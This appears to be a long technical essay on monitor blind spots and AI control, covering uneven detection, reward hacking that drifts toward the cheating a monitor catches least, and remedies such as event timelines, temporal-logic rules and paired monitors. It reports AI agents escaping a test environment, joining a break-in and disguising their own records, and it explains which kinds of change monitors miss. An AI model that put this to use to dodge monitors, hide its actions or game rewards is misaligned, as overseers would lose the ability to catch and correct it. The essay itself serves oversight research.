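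The number of such acts depends mainly on the rules the monitor enforces. Many rules set an order, a required step or a time limit, like those on approving payments, deleting secret keys and giving up administrator access. Breaking any of these can do serious harm even if the recording shows no suspicious object, name or amount. Other kinds of change seem less dangerous alone. A delivery at 3 a.m. is odd, but it is usually harmful only if something else is wrong, such as a missing box. For each rule, an operator can ask whether someone could break it by changing only one thing, and whether the monitor detects that kind of change.

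Dividing a task among several agents can also remove the trace. Hochberg (2026) notes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that a harmful plan can be made up of actions that each look harmless, so a monitor that checks agents one at a time may miss it. In the main real case so far, in July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test helped break into the systems of the company Hugging Face. They were much less subtle and, according to Hochberg, openly discussed tampering with their own records. The incident left plenty of evidence in content. Such evidence helps only if someone reviews it in time, and OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

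### Accidents and people with intent

For accidental faults, which don't target a monitor's weaknesses, the average detection rate is usually the right measure, as long as the tester weights each kind of fault by how often it occurs. But a monitor's alarms are a poor guide to what it misses, so an operator who relies on them can easily get those weights wrong. If the uneven monitor reviews 200 faults of each of the five kinds, it flags 800 of the 1,000, including only 60 of the kind it detects worst. An operator who counts alarms would conclude that this kind makes up 7.5% of faults, when it actually makes up 20%. It also makes up 140 of the 200 faults the monitor misses, or 70%.

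An attacker can choose a kind of violation that the uneven monitor tends to miss, but must first learn which kinds those are, which takes effort and is likely to set off alarms. Someone who knew nothing and tried one violation of each kind would avoid every alarm only about once in 57,000 times, assuming the detections are independent. The risk of being caught this way is a strong defense where people investigate every alarm. It is a weaker one where genuine alarms are rare, because a reviewer with 500 false alarms to get through may dismiss the real one.

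People often don't need to experiment, because they already know what the inspector can check. US employers, for example, report wages to the tax authority, but nobody else reports much of what self-employed people earn. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* puts the accuracy of reported wages at 99% and the net misreporting rate for income with little or no outside reporting at about 55%. GAO, the US government's audit office, also finds that accurate reporting is closely tied to whether a third party reports the income. This pattern is what one would expect if people cheat where detection is weakest, though some of the difference may come from honest mistakes, and employers also withhold tax from wages, which leaves less opportunity to cheat.

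*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017), a study of firms in Ecuador, gives more direct evidence that cheating moves when detection improves. The tax authority notified firms that their reported revenue was too low, and most didn't respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, but for every extra dollar of revenue they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, which are harder to verify. Total tax collected hardly rose. Some of the costs may have been genuine, since a firm that hides a sale may also hide what it spent on it, but Carrillo and colleagues interpret the pattern as firms overstating costs to offset the extra revenue. An operator who improves a monitor's detection of one kind of change should likewise check whether violations have moved to the kind it now detects least well.

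### Training that favours whatever goes unflagged

Something with no intent can also come to exploit a weak spot. Most rapid malaria tests in Africa react to one protein, and some parasites lack the gene for it. The tests miss these parasites, so patients may go untreated and the parasites can spread. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* studied 12,572 people in border areas and estimates that the tests would miss 9.7% of cases for this reason. It proposes that treating only people who test positive strongly favoured these parasites.

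Such a failure can look like success. In Sweden, two widely used tests missed a variant of chlamydia because it lacked the piece of DNA they were designed to detect. According to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, doctors discovered the variant in 2006 while investigating an unexpected 25% fall in recorded cases in one area. By then it accounted for up to 64% of cases in some places. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) found it across the country, regardless of which test local clinics used.

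A rise in undetected cases doesn't prove that a test or monitor selected for them. *Malaria control and the unexpected spread of diagnostic-resistant Plasmodium falciparum in Peru* finds that parasites that rapid tests miss took over in one region where people had made little use of those tests. One lineage spread after an intense control campaign had greatly reduced the number of parasites.

An AI can undergo similar selection in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Suppose a developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. Hochberg calls cheating "concealed" if the monitor detects it less often than other cheating, whatever the reason. The kind of cheating that the monitor is worst at detecting fits this definition even if the model has no wish to hide anything.

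In Hochberg's mathematical model, success earns a reward of 1 and cheating costs *k*. The monitor detects ordinary cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with probability *d*ₖ, and concealment costs a further *c*. The average payoffs are

ordinary cheating: 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*

concealed cheating: 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*.

Training favours concealed cheating over ordinary cheating if *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*, that is, if the gap in detection exceeds the cost of concealment. The gap matters here rather than the average. With illustrative costs of *k* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, the two monitors have these effects:

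| | Uneven monitor (90% and 30%) | Even monitor (80% and 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of cheating in the better-detected kind | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Payoff of cheating in the weakest kind | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Share of the favoured cheating that the monitor flags | 30% | 80% |
| Cheating beats honest work if the task's chance of being impossible exceeds | 31% | 81% |

The last row assumes that honest work on a solvable task lowers the model's net reward by 0.2 and that giving up on an impossible task doesn't lower it. If the model is confident that it can solve a task, honest work is its best option with either monitor, so the penalty works as intended. On impossible tasks, some cheating remains worthwhile for the model with either monitor. The even monitor still flags most of it. With the uneven monitor, the share of cheating that gets flagged falls from 90% to 30%, which a developer could easily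 mistake for an improvement.

The change may take a while to appear, because concealed cheating is rare at first. In Hochberg's model, the time it takes to overtake ordinary cheating on impossible tasks is proportional to the logarithm of how many times rarer it was at the start, so starting a million times rarer instead of a thousand times rarer only doubles the time. A few weeks of good results after a penalty are therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone.

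Experiments partly support this account. Hochberg cites one in which prolonged training against a monitor left a model cheating but no longer revealing its intent. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, come close to testing an even monitor against uneven ones. They found that monitors with purely random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Weaknesses also carried over to other AI judges, though less to more capable ones. The experiments used one small model and tasks with known loopholes, so the effects may differ in size when leading models are trained.

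Other evidence is more favourable to penalties. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs of code-writing models, looking for ones that passed the visible tests far more often than the full set. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the largest penalty. Such a gap doesn't prove deliberate cheating, but the result shows that penalties don't necessarily make matters worse. Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the model's exact conditions apply to language models.

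The general idea doesn't depend on that one model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training on feedback from people who see only part of what an AI does can favour behaviour that merely looks good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes anything an evaluation doesn't cover as a lasting opportunity for the AI to exploit. According to Hochberg, OpenAI acts on this risk by leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something during training, so that training doesn't teach models to avoid those monitors. The drawback is that the flagged behaviour keeps its reward. Developers can avoid this trade-off by removing the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing a faulty test, but they can repair only the faults they know about.

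### AI control and what it assumes

AI control aims to limit the harm an AI could do if it turned out to be untrustworthy. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes it as a way to benefit from a model that may be compromised without first being certain whether it is. Google DeepMind's version, set out in *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), relies on safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and limits on access. The roadmap calls this approach a second line of defence in case efforts to give the AI good aims have failed.

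AI control is deliberately based on worst-case assumptions. Phuong and colleagues treat certain agents as adversaries that cooperate with one another and try hard to avoid detection. Under that assumption, the important measure of a monitor is its lowest score among the kinds of change that could do serious harm, and its average is almost irrelevant. The argument that uneven perception makes a monitor insecure is stronger here than in any other setting where people use monitors.

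In July 2026, Phuong and colleagues judged that current models don't fit this description because they aren't strategic and aren't egregiously misaligned, which would mean pursuing seriously harmful aims of their own. Yet some of the agents in that month's break-in tried to disguise their records because they wrongly believed that someone would audit them. So an AI may try to avoid a check even when it is only pursuing a good test score. The break-in doesn't show whether current AIs could identify the kind of change a monitor is worst at noticing.

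A monitor used for control must also be trustworthy, which for Phuong and colleagues means that it isn't capable of dangerous scheming. Such a model is often weaker than the agent it watches, and they accept that it can help only while the gap in capability is small. In tests of both video and text, small models had the most trouble with order, so the models that are easiest to trust may also have the most uneven perception.

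Deterrence also works differently with an AI. In the inspection game, the inspectee wants to avoid punishment, but Phuong and colleagues point out that an AI has no job to lose and no prosecution to fear. If being caught has no consequences for the AI, a monitor that misses anything would not deter it. The monitor then has to catch harmful actions in time for someone to stop them, which makes each miss more serious than it would be with a person. A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model, so if one copy can exploit a weakness in the monitor, all of them may be able to.

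### When another safeguard covers the gap

Few systems rely on a monitor alone. The bank's software might refuse any transfer without a recorded approval, in which case session B couldn't happen and the monitor wouldn't need to notice it. Ordinary programs can enforce many rules about order, count and duration, and these are often the rules that AI monitors handle badly. In Xu's experiment, a 20-line program did better than nine AI monitors. The best objection to the whole argument is that such programs can make an uneven monitor safe without improving the monitor.

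A second AI monitor is a less certain remedy. Suppose the first misses 70% of the weakest kind and the second misses 40%. Both would miss 28% if their errors were independent, and at most 40% however closely their errors matched. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of two models that judged the same claims. With that correlation, both monitors would miss about 34%.

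Other safeguards can fail at the same time as the monitor. In the July break-in, the agents first escaped from the test environment meant to contain them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for progress on isolating agents, identifying them and testing their safety, and notes that standard safety practices for agents are generally lacking. An operator shouldn't assume that another safeguard covers a kind of change the monitor detects poorly without testing that safeguard on it.

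Hard rules stop only what somebody thought to forbid. A program can require an approval before each payment, but it can't detect an unsafe sequence that nobody foresaw. Companies use AI monitors partly to catch such cases, where the monitor may be the only safeguard. The fourth premise is usually false, or easy to make false, for known rules that a program can enforce, but it is much more likely to be true for unforeseen harm. When it is true, a blind spot for order or timing is a security weakness.

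## Ways to cover what a monitor misses

The right remedy for a blind spot depends on its cause. This table matches the main causes to their remedies:

| Cause of the miss | Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input lacks the evidence | More frames from the right moment, reliable timestamps, or a person with the full recording | Tokens, storage and reviewers' time | The monitor misreads the new evidence |
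| The monitor has the evidence but doesn't use it | A written timeline of events | Extra model calls | The timeline omits an event or misplaces it |
| The monitor applies a known rule unreliably | An ordinary program that checks the rule | Writing the rules and labelling the events | The harm breaks no written rule |
| The cause is unknown or has no direct fix | A second monitor or a person with different weaknesses | More false alarms | Both miss the same change |

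### More frames from the right moment

At one frame per second, no monitor can exceed 60% balanced accuracy at telling which of two lasting changes came first if they happen a fifth of a second apart. Raising that limit to 95% requires 4.5 frames per second. An hour of footage at that rate uses over a million tokens even at low resolution, which is about as much as Gemini models can hold at once. Inspecting three seconds at 24 frames per second uses fewer than 5,000 tokens, but the monitor needs a way to find the right three seconds.

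In *Rethinking Video Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in November whether models benefit from choosing where to look. Each model first received an overview of the whole video at one frame per second. It could then request closer views, such as enlarged stills or short clips at up to 24 frames per second, with at most three rounds in all. For comparison, the same model also answered from the overview alone.

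The biggest gains came on FastAct, an in-house test of fast actions in sport, combat and dance. It has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the evidence needed to answer a question typically lasts 0.9 seconds. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 14.2 percentage points, Qwen 3.8 Flash 12.7 and Gemini 4 Argon 7.3. Qwen 3.7 Flash gained 3.0, which could be chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 18.9 points on the questions that needed the highest frame rate and 12.1 on the others, which would be expected if missing frames had caused many of its errors. Qwen 3.8 Flash gained about the same on both groups.

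The results were less impressive on Video-MME-v2, the broad test built from recent videos. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when models could take a closer look:

| Model | All questions | Action and motion | Order | Temporal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +3.8 | +4.3 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.9 | +5.7 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | +5.3 | +9.2 | +7.6 | −0.5 |
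| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | +5.5 |

Extra frames didn't help Gemini 3.6 Flash on questions about order, and Qwen 3.7 Flash got worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash also lost 1.2 points on TempCompass, another test of how well models understand time in videos. Some of these differences amount to only a few questions, but the results give no reason to expect extra frames to fix a weakness with order.

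One problem is that models abandon right answers. Qwen 3.7 Flash corrected 250 errors on Video-MME-v2 and spoiled 250 answers that had been right. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *d* of its right answers, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*.

On FastAct, Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected 61.0% of its errors and changed only 5.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by about 11 points. At the same rates, a monitor that was already 95% accurate would lose about two points, because it would have 19 right verdicts for every wrong one. Right verdicts on easy footage may be less likely to change, but it would be safer to allow a second look only when the monitor is unsure after the first.

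FastAct also makes the task easier than monitoring, because each question specifies the stretch of video to examine. Not all of the gain came from new frames. Qwen 3.8 Flash corrected 217 errors, but 87 of those answers were already right after the first round, before any close view had arrived. Zhang and colleagues gave the models different instructions and more computation as well as more footage, and they didn't separate the effects of these changes.

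### Reliable timestamps and referral to a person

Logs need to record when each call happened if a monitor is to check timing. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of agents' runs used to test defences. None had real timestamps; they recorded only the order of the calls. A monitor could use that order to check whether an approval came before a payment, but not how long before.

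Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve things about each event, including its time, who acted, which approval it relied on and how far to trust the source. The software that runs the agent has all of this when the agent makes a call, so recording it takes little extra work. The software should also write the timestamps, using a clock the agent can't change.

A field for approvals is useless if no one can approve anything while the agent works. In AgentDojo, the largest of the three collections, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of the runs contain an approval before the change.

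The monitor also has to check where an entry came from. Kekatos and colleagues found that text from an untrusted source could pass for a genuine account record and cause a rule that relied on earlier records to give a wrong result. They changed the rule to accept only information returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped every case they tested without reducing detection or adding false alarms, but it wouldn't help if the system answering the lookup were compromised.

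If better recording isn't possible, the monitor can withhold judgment and refer the case to a person, which the leading models of late 2026 do reliably when told to. This works well only if unclear cases are rare. In the example of the machine and its cover, with changes one second apart and a frame every five seconds, 80% of cases are unclear and would need human review. A reviewer with the same frames can't tell which change came first either, so the operator has to keep the full video at least until someone has reviewed the case.

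### Writing events into a timeline

A monitor that has the evidence but doesn't use it may do better with an explicit timeline, a written list of events and their times. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STRAND*, built a system that makes one in four steps:

1. It cuts the video into 15-second pieces, and a model lists what each person or object does in each piece, with times.
2. An ordinary program decides which entries refer to the same person or object and sorts them by time.
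3. For each question, a model picks out the relevant part of the timeline.
4. A model answers from that part and 64 frames spread over the whole video.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 88 videos, averaging about three minutes, with 977 yes-or-no questions. In one football clip, two players shoot and a third blocks one of the shots. The main question is whose shot the third player blocked, and the supporting questions are about who passed, who shot and which shot came first. A model gets credit for "faithful accuracy" only if it answers the main question and all of its supporting questions correctly. A model that always gave the more common answer would score 19.1%.

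The system had a faithful accuracy of 59.4% when it used Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash alone got 28.7%, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38.9%, and the best model without a timeline, Qwen3-VL-32B, got 46.1%. In a fairer comparison, where the same Qwen model got the same number of frames with and without the timeline, it scored 54.2% with the timeline and 41.5% without. With an equal number of tokens, it scored 52.8% with the timeline and 45.1% without.

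Nguyen and colleagues then scrambled the timeline, keeping its entries but destroying their order. These are the scores on the main questions alone, where guessing gives about 50%:

| What the answering model received | Gemini system | Qwen system |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and timeline | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| Frames only | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Timeline only | 73.6% | 58.1% |
| Frames and scrambled timeline | 65.3% | 54.1% |

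The Gemini system's drop from 77.1% to 65.3% with a scrambled timeline shows that it relies on the order of events. But it scored 75.7% with no timeline, only 1.4 points below its score with a correct one, and Nguyen and colleagues treat a gap that small as a tie. The timeline did help the Qwen system, adding 7.5 points. Both systems did much worse with a scrambled timeline than with none, so a monitor that records events in the wrong order may do worse than one that doesn't record them.

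The size of Gemini's gain is also puzzling. Without a timeline, Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.7% on the main questions in the headline comparison and 75.7% in this one. Something other than the timeline, perhaps the instructions, must explain most of that difference.

Even with a timeline, the systems were much better at identifying events than at ordering them. The Gemini system correctly answered 78.8% of supporting questions about single facts and 61.4% of those about the order of two events. The Qwen system scored 75.4% and 56.2%. Guessing would get about 50% of the order questions right, so the Qwen system was only slightly better than chance on them.

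The timeline may also leave out a detail that later matters, because the model writes it before receiving any question. The linking program treats anyone who returns after more than 15 seconds out of sight as a new person, and it may merge two people who look alike within that time. This is a serious limitation for the suitcase example, in which one person leaves a suitcase and another in the same coat collects it.

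Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the method needs 2.3 times as many model calls as asking a model directly. That figure assumes about 40 questions per video, so the calls used to build the timeline are spread across many questions. A monitor that checked one rule per video would need about 14 calls instead of one, and a monitor that checked ten rules would need about 32 instead of ten.

### Checking order and omission with fixed rules

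Once the times of events are in a list, an ordinary program can compare them without error. For logs this is the best remedy for known rules, and temporal logic offers a precise way to write them. The rule for the payment log would be:

□ ∀*i*, *x* (transfer(*i*, *x*) → ◆ approved(*i*, *x*))

Here □ means "at every point in the log", ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "only if", and ◆ means "now or earlier". The whole formula means that the agent may transfer amount *x* for invoice *i* only if the manager has already approved that amount for that invoice.

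In session A, the program reaches the transfer at 10:07, finds the approval from 10:03 and passes the session. In session B, it reaches the transfer at 10:03, finds no approval and raises the alarm. The approval at 10:07 doesn't cancel the violation, so the verdict is the same whether the program runs live or afterwards. The rule includes the invoice and the amount, so approval of a different payment doesn't count.

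This rule would still let the agent pay the same invoice twice on one approval. To prevent that, the operator needs a second rule that forbids a transfer if one has already been made for the same invoice. The operator can also put a time limit on ◆, so that an approval expires after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues checked a similar rule about consent to export data. Their program accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one 48 hours after. The researchers wrote the test logs themselves, so the result shows that such rules can handle elapsed time, but not how well they work in practice.

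Rules about omission need a deadline. If an agent must give up administrator access within ten minutes, the program can raise the alarm when the ten minutes are up. Without a deadline, the agent might still do it at any point before the session ends. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that handles this by not letting the agent finish until the task is complete. Some other rules can't be checked in advance. For example, the rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can't refer to a later call or to output that a tool hasn't yet produced, so they can require an approval before a payment but can't make the payment depend on the bank's reply to it.

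### When the log or the labels are wrong

The logic is exact, but it may be applied to inexact input. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, such as requiring an approval before any payment, to recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. These logs contain no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment, as a simple keyword search would have.

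A more selective rule used information in the logs to flag only payments to recipients who hadn't appeared in earlier account records. Compared with the general payment rule, it cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, and detection of attacks fell from 79% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but across 700 runs by many models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

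Someone also has to translate the log into events such as "transfer" and "approved". Kekatos and colleagues did this with a program that looks for keywords in tool names. On 54 names that they also labelled by hand, 90% of the program's labels were right, and it found 84% of the labels it should have assigned. Early on, the program treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it mislabelled unrelated tools with "Slack", the messaging service, in their names. Correcting this and one similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

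Small labelling errors can cause many false alarms. If the program fails to recognise 5% of approvals, it will flag 5% of properly approved payments, or 500 in 10,000, even though the rule is perfect. In a session with ten approved payments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the program also fails to recognise 5% of transfers, it can catch at most 95% of unapproved ones.

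The best way to avoid such errors is to write rules in terms of exact tool calls, as *AgentLTL* (2026) does. A monitor can check whether the agent called the bank's transfer function without interpreting any text, but checking whether a manager approved a payment may require interpretation if the approval is an email that reads "fine by me, but check the total". *MENTOR* uses a language model to turn such text into events, which can bring back some of the unreliability that the rules were meant to remove. An operator can avoid this by having managers approve payments with a button instead of an email.

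Rules also can't judge what free text means. Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules on R-Judge, a collection of runs where much of the harm is leaked private information, misinformation or unsafe advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is little better than guessing. An AI monitor is still necessary for that kind of content.

### Agents' runs as graphs and symbols

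Programs can also look for general signs of trouble without a separate rule for every task. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which converts a programming agent's run into two simpler forms as it happens. One is a graph with a point for each distinct action and arrows showing what the agent did next. If the agent keeps returning to the same actions, the graph contains a loop. The other is a sequence of phases, such as finding the fault, reproducing it, repairing it and testing the repair. If the agent submits a repair without testing it, the testing phase is missing from the sequence.

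Fixed rules detect these patterns without a language model. LivePlan blocks the most worrying actions, such as submitting an untested repair, and allows less serious ones but advises the agent about them. Across three models and two tests, it raised the share of software faults the agents fixed by 5 to 15 percentage points and added an average of $0.08 to the cost of each task.

Much of that gain came from the advice rather than the monitoring. On the harder test, the rules added 5 to 15 points when a stronger model could write the advice, but only 2 to 6 with ready-made advice. Asking the stronger model for advice every five steps, without the rules, added 2 to 13. Liu and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, but not how many skipped phases the rules caught, and they acknowledge that the list of signs may be incomplete. A sequence of phases also contains little detail,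 so an agent that runs an irrelevant test might still seem to have tested its repair.

PrefixGuard, Huang and colleagues' early-warning system, learns its symbols from past runs instead. It assigns each step to one of 16 or 32 types of event, and a small neural network updates the estimated risk of failure after each step. It runs without a language model. With the threshold set to flag about 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures, depending on the collection of tasks.

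Huang and colleagues also turned the learned events into a small diagram of states that a person can inspect, with an average of 5 to 32 states depending on the setting. These diagrams kept about 91% of the network's score for ranking risky runs above safe ones. They lose some information about order, because different histories can lead to the same state. One state had an estimated failure risk of 13.8%. Adding a rule that the agent must look something up between any two changes split its cases into three groups:

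| History before reaching the state | Risk of failure within three steps |
|---|---|
| Looked something up since the last change | 9.8% |
| Hasn't yet looked anything up since the last change | 15.8% |
| Made two changes without a lookup between them | 30.8% |

Tracking the order of steps gave no consistent advantage overall. A version that pooled the steps without tracking their order did slightly better than PrefixGuard on two of the four collections and slightly worse on the other two. A monitor that gives good warnings of failure therefore isn't necessarily using order.

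Checking specific rules revealed problems that the outcome hid. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs by customer-service agents against five shop policies and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that passed the test. In one failed run, an agent processed a return before an exchange. The customer might have accepted both actions, but the return changed the order's status and blocked the exchange, which was the customer's main request.

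### A second monitor with different weaknesses

When nobody knows why a monitor misses a change, a second one may catch it. Suppose the first monitor catches 95% of content errors and 30% of order errors, with 2% false alarms. The second catches 40% and 95%, with 3% false alarms. An alarm from either is enough. If their misses are independent, the combined hit rates are

content: 1 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 97%

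order: 1 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 96.5%.

If the two monitors' false alarms are also independent, their combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5%. Some of the improvement might come from raising more alarms, so the table also shows the first monitor alone with its threshold lowered until it raises as many alarms as the pair. The lowered-threshold calculation assumes the bell curves described earlier.

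| Set-up | Content errors caught | Order errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95% | 30% | 2% |
| First monitor with a lower threshold | 98% | 45% | 5% |
| First monitor and a copy that makes the same mistakes | 95% | 30% | 2% |
| Both monitors, independent errors | 97% | 96.5% | 5% |
| Both monitors, misses overlapping as much as possible | 95% | 95% | 3–5% |

The last row is the most reassuring because the pair catches at least as many errors of each kind as the better of the two monitors, however much their misses overlap. Each monitor is strong where the other is weak, so the lowest score rises from 30% to at least 95%. That score is the one that matters against someone who can choose which kind of error to make. By contrast, pairing the first monitor with a copy of itself would catch only 51% of order errors, even if their misses were independent.

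Requiring both monitors to agree before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to 0.06%, but it would remove the advantage of pairing them, because the pair would catch only 38% of content errors and 28.5% of order errors.

When bad sessions are rare, the extra false alarms can far outnumber the extra detections. If 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a wrong order, the first monitor catches 3 and raises about 200 false alarms, while the pair catches nearly all 10 and raises about 490. A program that checks a fixed rule is often the best second monitor, because it can be almost perfect at checking order and adds hardly any false alarms if the labels are accurate.

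Evidence from AI monitors supports choosing a second monitor for its strengths. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) cites an experiment in which the best group of three differently instructed monitors gained 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor, although even groups of five didn't consistently beat a single, much stronger model.

Different models may still fail together if they rely on the same information. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small models check payments, with four models reading each of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. False information that reliably led monitors to approve a fraudulent payment affected only those that read the source containing it. Zanolini therefore compared counting votes with requiring approval from monitors reading at least two sources. The two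 methods were equally safe, but counting votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while counting sources blocked 0.9%.

Counting sources also has limits. In the worst case measured, no way of combining the twelve models could stop every fraudulent payment while letting every correct one through. Adding a program that compares the payment's details with the records made it possible to do both for the attacks tested. For the payment log, one monitor could read the agent's log while a second check gets the approval time directly from the approvals program.

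Comparing monitors' verdicts won't reveal the errors they share because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out, consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect. To find them, the operator has to run both monitors on recordings already known to be bad and count how many both miss. If the monitors in the example above erred independently, they would both miss about 35 of 1,000 order errors. The most they could both miss is 50.

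### People as the second watcher

People may be a poor choice for the second watcher when recordings are long or changes are unexpected, because they do much worse then. They did much better than most models at detecting shuffled or reversed clips, but in those tests the clips were short and people knew what to look for.

Levin, Seiffert and colleagues (2018), in *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn*, showed 80 students four instructional recordings of a computer screen. In each, something such as an icon or a coloured area changed once, while the screen went blank for a tenth of a second. The students knew that a change was coming and that a short tone would accompany it, yet they caught only 57% of the changes. Failing to notice a change when something briefly interrupts the view is called change blindness.

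Eye tracking showed that in 60% of the misses, the students had looked at the changed area for at least a sixth of a second both before and after the change. Students who had missed the change could still pick which of two versions had been on the screen 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had often kept some memory of the object but hadn't compared the two versions, and some AI monitors similarly fail to use evidence they have.

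Change blindness can also keep people from noticing that one person has replaced another. *The hazards of perception* describes an experiment in which a stranger started talking to each pedestrian, and workmen then carried a door between them. Behind the door, another person took the stranger's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed.

Experience with security cameras may not help people notice unexpected events. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 84 soldiers who regularly watched security footage and 87 people with no such experience to describe anything suspicious in a staged scene. While a group argued and apparently dealt drugs, a woman appeared behind them for nine seconds. In one version she left a parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate. Overall, 66% of viewers failed to report her correctly, and the rate was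 55% among those who saw the parcel version. The overall miss rate fell to 39% when any mention of a person in the background counted as a success.

The soldiers did no better than the novices, and watching for 43 minutes instead of two made no significant difference. But when Näsholm and colleagues told 20 other people to look for the pirate or the parcel, all 20 saw the pirate. A person, like an AI monitor, does far better when told what to check. The operator should give a reviewer a short clip and a precise question, such as "Was the power off before the cover came off?", instead of giving them an hour of footage and asking them to report anything odd.

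People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage search in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Someone reviewing the pair's alarms in the earlier example would be in a similar position, since only about 2% of those alarms are genuine. If that person also dismissed 30% of the genuine alarms, the share of order errors caught would fall from 96.5% to about 68%. Mixing known bad recordings into the queue would make targets less rare and provide a way to measure how many the reviewer misses, but it would take up some of the reviewer's time.
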